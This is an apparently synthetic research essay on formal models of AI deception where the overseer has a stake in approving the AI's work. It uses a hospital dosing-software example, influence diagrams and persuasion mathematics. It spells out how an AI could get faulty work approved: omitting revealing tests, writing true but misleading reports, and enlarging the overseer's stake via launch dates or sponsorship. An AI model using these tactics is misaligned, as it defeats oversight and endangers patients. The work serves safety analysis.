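# Modelling the overseer as an interested party in formal analyses of AI deception

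## How formal models of AI incentives represent the overseer

A formal model of AI deception is a small mathematical description of a situation in which an AI system can do better by misleading whoever judges its work. Researchers build such models to find out when deception benefits the AI and what would remove that benefit. They usually describe the AI in some detail (what it knows, what its training rewards, what it can hide) and treat the judge as a measuring device.

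An AI agent might, for example, deliver a piece of work such as a change to the software a hospital uses to calculate doses. The work is either safe or unsafe, and the AI knows more about it than anyone else does. An overseer, who may be a person, a committee or another AI, looks at the work and the AI's account of it, then approves or rejects the work. This decision is the verdict. The principal is the party the checking is meant to serve, in this case the hospital and its patients. Something close to this already happens. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, describes agents that quite commonly cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and do not make the cheating clear in what they deliver.

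An incentive analysis works out which behaviour is rewarded, given how someone judges it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs. People had long used these diagrams to help decision-makers choose well, but the paper uses them to predict what a system will do after training on a given objective. One of its examples is a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The program can get clicks by matching posts to a user's interests, or by showing polarising posts that make the user click more predictably. Both increase its reward, though the designers don't want it to manipulate users.

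None of this requires an AI that schemes in any human sense. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" only for cases where the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the AI reasons about rewards. In the hospital example, if training rewards approval and an honest note about a fault leads to rejection, the AI is incentivized to leave out the note unless the overseer would find the fault and report it. Whether the AI has this incentive therefore depends heavily on the formal model's assumptions about the overseer.

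### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party delegates a task to another who wants something different and who knows or does things the first cannot see. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) distinguish hidden information (a seller knows that a used car is defective) from hidden action (an employee slacks when nobody can measure effort).

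A gold mine example illustrates hidden action. The owner cannot see whether the miner works hard, but can see whether the mine yields $2,000 or $500 of gold. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, because hard work takes effort and earns nothing extra. A $100 bonus, paid only for the larger find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

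Rauba and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks to other agents that may covertly pursue their own goals. Their supervisor is also the principal, so it suffers when the work it checks is bad. In much real oversight, the principal relies on someone else to check the work. Suppose, to extend the example, that the mine's owner lives abroad and relies on a foreman to count the gold, and that the foreman's bonus grows with the count. The owner now has two agents to worry about, and a miner who wants to cheat will look for a way that also benefits the foreman.

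### Readouts, errors and stakes

The simplest models assume a faithful readout, meaning that the overseer's verdict matches the true quality of the work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which designs incentives for long-lived personal AI agents, is unusually explicit about how much depends on this assumption. Its mechanism rewards the agent for verified external outcomes and makes it respond more strongly to the principal's measurements. The mechanism does nothing to validate those measurements, so if they are wrong, the agent pursues the wrong thing more effectively.

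In other models, the overseer sees only evidence and updates its beliefs by a fixed rule. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, which weighs each possibility by how well it accounts for what the overseer saw. Suppose that 40 of every 100 deliveries are safe, and that a clean test report comes with all safe deliveries and half of unsafe ones. Clean reports accompany 40 safe deliveries and 30 unsafe ones, so an overseer who sees a clean report should put the chance of safety at 40 in 70, or about 57%.

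Whether 57% is enough depends on the payoffs. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, a 2025 paper on game theory and evaluations, sketches an evaluator who gets 0 if the AI stays undeployed, 1 if it behaves well in deployment and −1 if it does not. She should therefore approve the AI whenever it is more likely than not to be safe. She has payoffs but no stake, if a stake means something the overseer gains or loses from the verdict itself, regardless of whether it is right.

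An overseer without a stake in the verdict can still be fooled. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI that decides in advance what evidence it will reveal in each case, and a human who knows this policy, updates by Bayes' rule and gains only from correct guesses. With a single safe-or-unsafe question and the 40% prior probability that the work is safe, the AI in their construction sends a clean report for all the safe work and two thirds of the unsafe work. Out of 100 deliveries, 40 safe and 40 unsafe ones get clean reports, so a clean report leaves the overseer indifferent between approving and rejecting. The model breaks ties in the AI's favour, so the overseer approves all 80. The overseer is right 60 times in 100, no more often than if it rejected everything unread. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human also gains nothing over guessing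 from the prior when there are more questions, however many, if their answers are independent of one another. If the answers are correlated, the human can do better than guessing from the prior, but by at most 50%.

This overseer still forces the AI to let 20 of the 60 unsafe deliveries fail, because one more clean report for unsafe work would lead the overseer to reject every delivery with a clean report. Deception is easier when it can win approval with less distortion of the evidence, or less risk of rejection, than a disinterested overseer would require.

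Real overseers also make mistakes, and many models include these mistakes but assume they don't depend on who benefits. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) assumes a person whose final belief is a fixed weighted average of their starting belief and the Bayesian one. With equal weights, the overseer above would end up at about 49% instead of 57% and would reject the work. The averaging discounts good and bad reports by the same proportion. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses a much more general rule for distorting beliefs, also fixed in advance.

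The overseer's errors can be systematic and large. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), the evaluation covers only part of what makes work good, and the agent predictably neglects the rest. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reviews older findings on human monitors: people are bad at watching automated systems, they rely on a machine's recommendations instead of staying vigilant, and rules that require human oversight of government algorithms often lead to rubber-stamping. An AI could exploit all of these weaknesses even if the overseer had no interest in the outcome.

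To help distinguish errors caused by limitations such as fatigue from those caused by a stake in the outcome, a modeller can replace the overseer with an equally skilled one who would profit from rejection, keeping everything else the same. A tired reviewer would miss the same faults regardless of which decision was profitable. If the pattern of errors changes with the incentive, the model has to represent the overseer as an interested party.

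### Report, belief and search

A stake can act at three different points, and the AI's best strategy depends on which.

An overseer with a stake in approval may find a fault, be able to act on it, and still approve the work. A competent mechanic, for example, might see worn brakes but sign the certificate anyway because the customer owns a fleet of vans and might take them elsewhere. Similarly, the overseer in the hospital example finds the dosing fault but passes the work. An AI facing such an overseer doesn't need to hide the fault from them; it only has to avoid making approval embarrassing for them.

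Economic designs for honest auditing mainly address this route. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) models auditors who check add-on packages for language-model agents. The potential cheat is a human developer, not an AI. Auditors put down a deposit and lose part of it when they vote on the losing side. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, the honest ones nearly doubled their deposits over 600 rounds, while the malicious ones lost almost all of theirs. The proof that honesty is the only stable strategy assumes an honest majority, which is a strong assumption if most auditors gain from approvals. If most of them voted to approve a faulty package, the auditors who reported the fault would be penalised.

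An overseer's stake can also bias what they believe. A couple who have fallen in love with a house read the surveyor's paragraph on damp and sincerely conclude that it is nothing serious. In this case the AI does have to supply an argument, but a weak one will do if it supports what the overseer already wants to believe. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe sycophancy, a related habit of language models, as giving evaluators the answers they prefer and exploiting biases such as a weakness for flattery. The strength of the overseer's own bias is called wishfulness. It measures how far beliefs shift towards what their holder would like to be true, and it is zero for an ordinary Bayesian.

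Replacing the human with an AI judge may not remove this route. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) finds that AI agents can reach different conclusions from identical data, and that in particular settings their behaviour resembles motivated reasoning. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and one agent often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of whether the intermediate results suited its initial beliefs. The evidence is enough to justify checking AI judges for wishfulness, but not enough to assume they have it.

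Finally, an overseer's stake in the outcome can affect whether they look for evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper gets phones from a friendly supplier at a third of the usual price and deliberately avoids finding out where they came from by not asking. He tells no lie and may hold no false belief.

Overseers also look less hard for reasons that don't involve a stake, such as saving effort, so this route is easy to misidentify. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, an auditor earns a reward for catching bad work and incurs penalties for checking and for false alarms. As the AI improves, there is less bad work to catch, and the expected reward no longer justifies checking. In one of their training runs with language models, under a fixed set of rewards, the auditor flagged nothing 99.7% of the time at a mid-training check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026),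 an outside review of an argument by Google's AI laboratory that its models could not scheme successfully, raises objections of both kinds. It objects that human review will not keep up with the volume of AI output and that growing trust reduces scrutiny, which can both happen without the overseer having a stake. Its objection that economic and productivity incentives favour weaker oversight does involve a stake.

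*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a human who chooses how much effort *e*, from 0 to 1, to spend checking an AI's output. The AI errs with probability *p*, and the human catches an error with probability *q(e)*, which rises with effort at a diminishing rate, so an error gets through with probability *p*(1 − *q(e)*). An extension of this model gives the overseer a stake. The overseer loses *L* if unsafe work gets through, and loses *b*, the verdict payoff, by reporting a fault. The benefit of a little more effort is then *p* × *q′(e)* × (*L* − *b*), where *q′(e)* is the rate at which effort raises the chance of catching an error. The overseer stops adding effort when this benefit falls to the cost of the extra effort.

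In a numerical example, a quarter of the work is unsafe, *L* is 10, full effort costs 2 and half effort costs 1, and *q(e)* is 1 − (1 − *e*)². With no stake, the overseer chooses an effort of 0.6 and catches 84% of the unsafe work. With a verdict payoff of 4, effort falls to about 0.33 and the catch rate to 56%. At 6, the overseer stops looking, but would still report a known fault, because reporting it loses 6 and letting it through loses 10. In this model, a moderate stake severely weakens the search well before it stops overseers from reporting what they find, so a test of whether they report the faults they know about could detect no problem.

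### Who is deceived

The routes also differ in whether the AI deceives the overseer at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. The wishful overseer ends up with a false belief that they helped to produce. The overseer who signs off a known fault has no false belief about the work and goes along with the AI, leaving the principal unaware of the fault. The overseer who stopped searching is harder to classify, because in the example above they may know that a quarter of what they approve is unsafe without knowing which quarter.

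If a model defines deception by its effect on the overseer's beliefs, the case where the overseer goes along therefore counts as honest, even though the hospital gets the same faulty software.

### What existing work has joined

Most of what a fuller model needs already exists. Gabison and Xian list earlier attempts to treat AI alignment as a principal-agent problem, including a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield that draws on the economics of incomplete contracts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the human overseer as a player with their own reward function, who chooses between trusting the AI and overseeing it. That function could include a personal stake, though the paper focuses on how the two sides learn to cooperate when oversight is burdensome. Economists have studied the incentives of enforcers since at least Becker and Stigler's 1974 work, and have models of inspectors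 who collude with those they inspect.

Formal work on AI deception in which the overseer gains from approval appears to be rare. Agarwal and colleagues come closest. They cite the economic literature on enforcers and collusion, give the auditor rewards separate from the principal's goals, and train the auditor alongside the AI it checks. But their auditor's reward depends on catches, false alarms and the cost of checking, and it gains nothing from approval itself. It therefore becomes lax only because there is too little to find, not because it would prefer to find nothing.

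## An influence diagram with and without the overseer's stake

Influence diagrams are convenient for modelling an overseer's stake in the verdict, because adding it takes only a few extra arrows. The diagrams have three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent things that nobody in the diagram chooses, such as the weather. Decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes represent the payoffs that a decision-maker tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the decision-maker knows the earlier node's value before choosing.

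*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. Its payoff is the user's fitness, which depends on the recommendation and on how active the user is. The program can't observe activity directly and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity.

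### Control and response incentives

An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it can change its payoff by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues define this in *Agent Incentives* with a hypothetical. Suppose the program that recommends posts for clicks shows its usual post, but the user holds the opinions they would have had after seeing a polarising one. If the expected number of clicks changes, the user's opinions are a means of getting clicks.

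Let *U* be the agent's payoff under an optimal policy, and let *U*(*d* via *X*) be its payoff if a different decision *d* affected only the variable *X* and whatever depends on *X*. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of *U*(*d* via *X*) and *U* differ for some *d*, given what the agent knows when it chooses.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive on *X* is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to *X* and on from *X* to the agent's payoff, so the diagram alone shows where these incentives can arise, without any calculation. In the clicks example, posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the path exists. The designers could break it by rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Posts would still change opinions, but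 the changes would no longer affect the reward.

An agent has a control incentive on a variable only if it can influence that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with an older concept that also covered things the agent would like to change but can't. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive on the resignation if none of its moves can bring that about.

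A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. A response incentive is possible if a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after removing the information links that are of no use to the agent.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school. In their hypothetical, gender has no effect on grades, so an accurate program can ignore it. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the quality of their education. The program therefore has a response incentive on race, even though it never observes race. Withholding the name of the school removes this incentive.

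### Three diagrams of the hospital example

In the hospital example, the AI learns whether its first draft of the dosing software contains a fault. It then makes a single decision about whether to repair any fault and what to write in the report that accompanies the software. Approval raises its payoff, and the effort of making repairs lowers it.

In the simplest diagram, the verdict depends only on true quality:

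AI's decision → quality → verdict → AI's payoff

In the faithful readout, the AI also writes a report, but no arrow leads from the report to the verdict. The AI has a control incentive on quality but none on the report, because it would gain nothing from a misleading report. It can also have a response incentive on the fault in the draft, since a repair is worth the effort only if there is a fault.

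In a more realistic diagram, the overseer sees the report and not the quality itself:

AI's decision → report → verdict → AI's payoff

Quality still has an arrow to the report, because faulty software fails some tests. The AI now has control incentives on both quality and the report. It can get approval by repairing the fault or by leaving out the test that would expose it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse a similar diagram in which an AI labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. They note that such diagrams often leave the developers, or whatever mechanism evaluates the AI, implicit, and they add an evaluator who rewards a label when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally across all circumstances will give the evaluator's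 answer instead of its own belief. Training may produce such an AI even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes on harder code and the training method doesn't favour honest AIs over equally capable ones.

To give the overseer a stake, the modeller has to make the verdict the overseer's own decision. The overseer gets a utility node, with arrows from the quality of the work, the verdict and the stake. The overseer knows the report and the stake when choosing the verdict, so both have information links to it. The AI's payoff still depends on the verdict.

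This diagram has two decision-makers. The tutorial *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram covers only one, while a multi-agent influence diagram captures the strategic behaviour that arises when several agents respond to one another. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add causal meaning to the arrows and call the result a causal game. The most detailed version, the structural causal game, can also be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the AI problems that researchers have modelled with these frameworks.

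Several recent papers do model the evaluator as an agent, but its payoff depends only on judging well. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human deciding whether to deploy an AI that reports its own capabilities. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a standard training arrangement in which a "critic" scores the choices of an "actor". The actor's payoff is the score, and the critic loses the square of its prediction error. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, 2026) uses security games instead of causal diagrams. It casts auditors, evaluators and deployers as defenders against attackers such as malicious actors, a division that doesn't fit an auditor who profits when an attack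 goes unnoticed.

None of the causal work of 2025 and 2026 appears to give the overseer a stake in the verdict itself. The diagram with a stake, and the incentives derived from it below, therefore extend these papers' methods and are not results that the papers prove.

The criteria for control and response incentives apply only to diagrams with a single decision, so the extension needs one more step. The modeller has to work out how the overseer would respond to each combination of report and stake, then treat that response as a fixed rule. The verdict becomes a chance node with arrows from the report and the stake. Foxabbott and colleagues similarly fix the policies of all agents but one, which leaves a decision problem for the remaining agent.

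Fixing the overseer's rule hides the fact that how much they should trust a clean report depends on how the AI writes its reports, which in turn depends on what the overseer will accept. The rule has to be a best response to the AI's actual behaviour. Hammond and colleagues show such dependencies by giving each decision rule, and each setting of the game, its own node. In the hospital diagram, an arrow would run from the terms of the overseer's bonus to their rule for approving software, and another from that rule to the AI's rule for writing reports. A change in the bonus could therefore change what the AI writes, even if nobody altered the AI's own reward.

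### Observing the stake and enlarging it

When the overseer has a stake, the AI still has control incentives on quality and on the report, but it also has a reason to find out who is judging the work. One overseer might lose a bonus if the launch slips, while another earns the same salary either way. A vague sentence about untested cases might satisfy the first, while the second would ask what it meant. An AI that can tell them apart can write the careful report only for the overseer who requires it. In the diagram's terms, knowing the stake is valuable, and if the AI does know it, there can be a response incentive on it.

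An AI can do worse by misjudging the evaluator's payoffs, as the rest of Foxabbott and colleagues' example shows. Their human can see the AI's true capabilities and cares only about whether it reports them honestly. The AI wrongly believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, can't see them and will reject an AI that displays them. It therefore always presents itself as weak. When it is strong, the human refuses to deploy it, though they would have deployed it if it had told the truth. An AI that mistakes a disinterested overseer for a self-interested one could fail in a similar way, by sending a thin report to someone who will check it.

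Even if nobody told the AI about the bonus, it could infer the stake from a job title, a launch date in the project files or a record of past approvals, much as the high school carried information about race in the university example. If the hospital removed all these clues, the response incentive would disappear. But the information would still be worth having, so an AI able to search for more clues would have a reason to do so.

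If someone fixed the stake before the AI began work and the AI has no way to change it, the AI's position resembles that of the chess program. It would benefit from a more dependent overseer but has no control incentive on the overseer's dependence. This changes when an action of the AI affects the stake, which creates a new path:

AI's decision → overseer's stake → verdict → AI's payoff

The AI then has a control incentive on the stake. It could propose an early launch date for the overseer to announce to the board, or suggest that the overseer be the project's public sponsor. It could also submit the harmless parts of the software first, so that a later rejection would call the overseer's earlier approvals into question. None of these actions requires a false statement about the software, and each could look like ordinary project management.

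An influence diagram can't contain loops, so it needs one node for the initial stake, which the AI observes before deciding, and another for the stake at the time of the verdict, which the AI's decision changes. Everitt and colleagues do the same for the recommender, with separate nodes for the user's original and influenced opinions.

The closest published concept to this incentive is "manipulation" in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012), which predates most work on AI deception. The paper uses the term for steering another agent by affecting that agent's payoff. It distinguishes manipulation from signalling, in which an agent's action conveys information, and from controlling what the other agent can find out. Writing a misleading report would be signalling, withholding the test logs would be controlling information, and enlarging the overseer's stake would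 be manipulation. This definition is broader than the everyday one. If the overseer cares about quality, honest work such as repairing the fault also counts as manipulation, because it raises what the overseer can expect from approving the software. To single out the harmful case, a modeller has to check whether the AI influences the overseer through the stake or through the quality of the work.

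Developers could remove some of these incentives by changing what they reward. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action. This agent has control incentives on the immediate consequences of each action but not on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has them on everything that follows. In the hospital, this method should remove the incentive to spend weeks tying the overseer to the project to influence a later verdict.

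MONA would help less with a stake that the overseer already has. The *MONA* analysis treats approval as a payoff for the AI, not as a decision by someone with their own interests. An overseer whose bonus depends on the launch might approve a step because it brings the launch closer, and training would then reinforce such steps even though the AI never looks beyond the current one.

### The size of the incentive

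A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, because some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce it. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that the modeller must already know the causal relationships.

If the human in Foxabbott and colleagues' example also gains a verdict payoff *b* for deploying the AI, whether or not it is honest, the AI's incentive to tell the truth depends on the size of *b*. Deploying an AI that the human knows to be dishonest is then worth *b* − 5. If *b* is 1 or 4, the human still refuses to deploy it, and the AI still does best by telling the truth. If *b* is 6, the human deploys the AI whatever it reports, so the AI has no reason to be honest.

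The change is more gradual if the human can't tell whether the AI is honest. Suppose they believe it is honest with probability *p*. Deploying it is then worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) + *b*, so they deploy it when *p* is at least (5 − *b*)/6. They need to be about 83% confident without a stake, 50% with a *b* of 2, and about 17% with a *b* of 4. The arrows are the same in all these cases, so the diagram alone doesn't show whether a conflict of interest is trivial or makes the evaluation worthless. These figures assume that the stake doesn't affect the human's beliefs, but it would if the overseer were prone to wishful thinking.

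### Who counts as deceived

A control incentive on the report is not yet deception, since an honest report also influences the verdict. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues define deception within structural causal games, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

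1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent has a false belief about the proposition.
3. The deceiver does not believe the proposition.

The definition bases both belief and intention on behaviour, so it can be applied to an AI without a theory of its internals. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be content with the other policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

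Sahbane and colleagues analyse a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9, and only the army knows whether it is. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats.

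A weak army's bluff meets all three conditions. When the army defends, the opponent holds back as though it had seen a strong army, but it would have attacked had it seen the weakness, so the opponent has a false belief. The army knows it is weak, and it would prefer to retreat if the opponent were certain not to attack.

The definition also covers an overseer who draws a false conclusion from true but ambiguous evidence. Suppose the AI's report correctly states that the software passed every test, but doesn't mention that no test covered doses for children, where the AI knows there is a fault. The overseer, who would like to approve the software, concludes that it is safe. They would have rejected it if they had observed the fault, so they hold a false belief. The AI doesn't share that belief, and it left out the gap in the tests because mentioning it would have led to rejection, so the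 report is deceptive under the definition even though every sentence in it is true.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it states what the AI considers most probable. By this definition, "yes" is an honest answer if the overseer asks whether the software passed its tests. An AI could therefore answer every question honestly in their sense and still deceive the overseer in Ward and colleagues' sense, if nobody asked about children's doses.

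The AI no longer counts as deceiving the overseer if the overseer is so wishful that they would have approved the software even after reading about the gap. Approval then gives the AI no reason to prefer the shorter report, so it doesn't intentionally cause the approval by choosing that report. This is true even though the report is the same and the overseer is just as wrong.

An overseer who knowingly approves a fault has no false belief about it. An overseer whose stake is large enough to make them approve both safe and unsafe software acts the same way whatever they observe, so under the behavioural definition of belief they have no belief about its safety, even if they sincerely think it is safe. It is hard to infer someone's beliefs from their decisions when their stake determines those decisions.

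The hospital may still be a victim. Suppose it installs the software because the overseer approved it, but would have refused had it known about the fault. The hospital then has a false belief that the AI doesn't share. Whether the AI deceives the hospital depends on what earns the AI its reward. If the AI is rewarded when the software goes into use, it intends the installation and so deceives the hospital. An AI rewarded on approval doesn't intend the installation, because it would prefer a report that omits the fault even if the hospital were certain to install the software. It needs only the overseer's approval, so it doesn't deceive the hospital.

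The same test applies to the overseer, who deceives the hospital if their bonus depends on the launch. If the bonus depends only on signing, neither of them intends the installation, so under the definition nobody has deceived the hospital. Patients who receive the doses without making a decision can't be deceived in this sense either, because under the definition only agents who act on beliefs have them.

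This matters for safeguards that use the definition as a filter. Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of preventing deception during training. One removes the path from the AI's decision to the other agent's decision, so that the AI can't learn to influence it. This worked in the war game but failed in a second game, where the AI could earn a payoff only by telling another player something useful and occasionally gained more by misleading them. The AI learned nothing because, with the path removed, honest advice couldn't earn a payoff either. Their alternative, a shield, checks each new policy and rejects it if it is deceptive. The shield produced the best honest policy in both games.

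A shield seems the better choice for the hospital, which resembles the second game because the overseer needs the AI's report. But the shield's designer has to specify whose beliefs it checks. If it checks the overseer's, it will pass an AI whose overseer already knows about the fault, and if it checks the hospital's, it will still pass an AI whose reward depends only on approval.

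## Persuading an overseer who wants to believe the system is safe

Economists have modelled how having a stake in an outcome can distort a person's beliefs about it. In some versions of the model, this wishful thinking makes the person harder to mislead. The benchmark is how far an AI could persuade an overseer who isn't prone to wishful thinking.

### Persuading a Bayesian

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. The judge therefore convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so with no evidence she would acquit everyone. With complete evidence she would convict the 30 guilty defendants.

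The prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, but can choose what to investigate. The best choice is a set of tests that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The tests then incriminate 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the judge convicts all 60, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the tests.

The only limit Bayes' rule places on the prosecutor is that the judge's updated beliefs must average to her starting belief. She is certain of innocence in 40% of cases and thinks guilt 50% likely in the other 60%, so her average belief in guilt is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her starting belief.

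The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants approval. Suppose a share *m* of its work is safe, and the overseer approves when the probability of safety is at least *t*, which is higher than *m*. The AI does best by sending clean reports for all the safe work and for just enough unsafe work to bring the probability behind a clean report down to *t*. The share of unsafe work that the overseer approves is then

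*m*(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *m*)*t*]

Yachbes and Tardos' example is the case where *m* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.5. A stricter overseer has a higher *t* and lets less unsafe work through.

### How a wishful belief forms

*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) replaces the judge with someone who distorts their own beliefs. This person would like to be optimistic because expecting a good outcome is pleasant in itself. But being more optimistic than the evidence supports takes mental work, such as forgetting inconvenient facts or building elaborate stories around them. The person settles on the belief that best balances the pleasure against the effort.

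Let *p*(*s*) be the Bayesian probability of a state *s*, such as "the software is safe", and *h*(*s*) the probability that the person actually comes to hold. Their payoff from an action *a* in that state is *u*(*a*, *s*). If they intend to take action *a*, they choose *h* to maximise

Σ *h*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) − (1/ρ) Σ *h*(*s*) ln[*h*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)]

The first sum is the payoff the person looks forward to. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. ρ is the person's wishfulness, and a higher ρ reduces the penalty for distortion.

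Adding a little probability to a state brings *u*(*a*, *s*) in extra pleasure and costs (1/ρ)(ln[*h*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] + 1). At the best belief, pleasure minus cost must be the same for every state, because otherwise the person could gain by moving probability from one state to another. So ln[*h*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] equals ρ*u*(*a*, *s*) plus a constant, which means that

*h*(*s*) is proportional to *p*(*s*) × exp(ρ*u*(*a*, *s*))

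The person raises or lowers each state's probability according to how pleasant the state would be, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Substituting the best belief into the original expression shows that the person chooses the action with the largest Σ *p*(*s*) exp(ρ*u*(*a*, *s*)), as a Bayesian would if their payoffs were exp(ρ*u*) instead of *u*. The exponential gets steeper as it rises, so large gains weigh more heavily than they would for a Bayesian with payoffs *u*, and large losses weigh less.

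The formula limits wishful thinking in two ways. First, a state with a Bayesian probability of zero stays at zero, so conclusive proof of a fault convinces even the most hopeful overseer. In slides on the subject, Leahy (2017), whose earlier work with Andrew Caplin this model extends, calls this a ban on magical thinking. Second, an action with the same payoff in every state does not distort beliefs. An overseer who gets nothing for rejecting the work, whether or not it is safe, has no reason to deceive themselves when rejecting it.

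For a choice between approving and rejecting, write *A* for the payoffs from approval and *R* for those from rejection. The overseer approves when the Bayesian probability of safety is at least

*t* = *G* / (*G* + *H*)

where *G* = exp(ρ*R*(unsafe)) − exp(ρ*A*(unsafe)) and *H* = exp(ρ*A*(safe)) − exp(ρ*R*(safe)). For a Bayesian the formula is the same with plain payoffs instead of exponentials.

### Two overseers with the same Bayesian threshold

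Suppose that 30% of an AI's deliveries are safe and that two people could judge them. Overseer A, who runs the project, gains 1 by approving safe work, loses 3 by approving unsafe work, and gets 0 for rejecting anything. Overseer B, an outside tester whose fee depends on being right, gains 1 by approving safe work, gains 3 by rejecting unsafe work, and otherwise gets 0. This example applies Augias and Barreto's formulas to AI oversight, which their paper does not discuss.

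If A and B are both Bayesian, they behave identically. Each approves when *p* is at least 3(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of 0.75. The AI can then get 14% of its unsafe work past either of them.

With a wishfulness of 1, A's threshold is (1 − e⁻³)/(e − e⁻³), or about 0.36, and B's is (e³ − 1)/(e³ + e − 2), or about 0.92. Out of 70 unsafe deliveries, A approves roughly 54 (about 77.5%) and B approves roughly 3 (about 4%).

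The difference between A and B comes from an extra 3 that B receives whenever the work is unsafe, whatever B decides. Their payoffs are otherwise the same. A Bayesian ignores the extra 3 because no verdict can change it, but it gives a wishful thinker a reason to hope for a fault. A modeller who records only that each overseer needs 75% confidence therefore can't tell A from B, although A is more than five times as easy to fool as a Bayesian and B is less than a third as easy.

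Augias and Barreto prove that wishful thinking favours an action if it offers the highest possible payoff and has the larger gap between its good and bad outcomes. Approval has both features for A, and rejection has both for B. When each action has one of the features, the result depends on ρ. If A also gained 2 for rejecting unsafe work, rejection would offer the highest payoff but approval would still have the larger gap. A Bayesian with these payoffs has an approval threshold of 0.83, while a wishful thinker's threshold is about 0.79 when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.90 when ρ is 2.

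Wishful thinking often makes people less cautious. In one of the paper's applications, a health agency wants people to take a preventive treatment, but people would prefer to believe that they are at low risk and don't need it. With Augias and Barreto's illustrative values, a Bayesian accepts the treatment once the chance of being at high risk reaches about 27%, while someone with a ρ of 2 doesn't accept it until the chance reaches about 69%. Wishful thinking helps the persuader in another of the paper's examples, where a broker earns a flat fee for selling a risky investment and always does better with a wishful client than with a Bayesian one. Overseer A resembles the client, since rejecting the software, like declining to invest, brings no gain and no risk.

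The formula also describes what each overseer sincerely believes. When the evidence puts the probability of safety just above 36%, A approves the work and is about 97% sure that it is safe. Just below that point, A rejects the work and holds the undistorted belief that it is 36% likely to be safe. If A and B sit on the same panel and read a report that puts the probability of safety at 60%, A will be about 99% sure that the work is safe and B about 93% sure that it is not.

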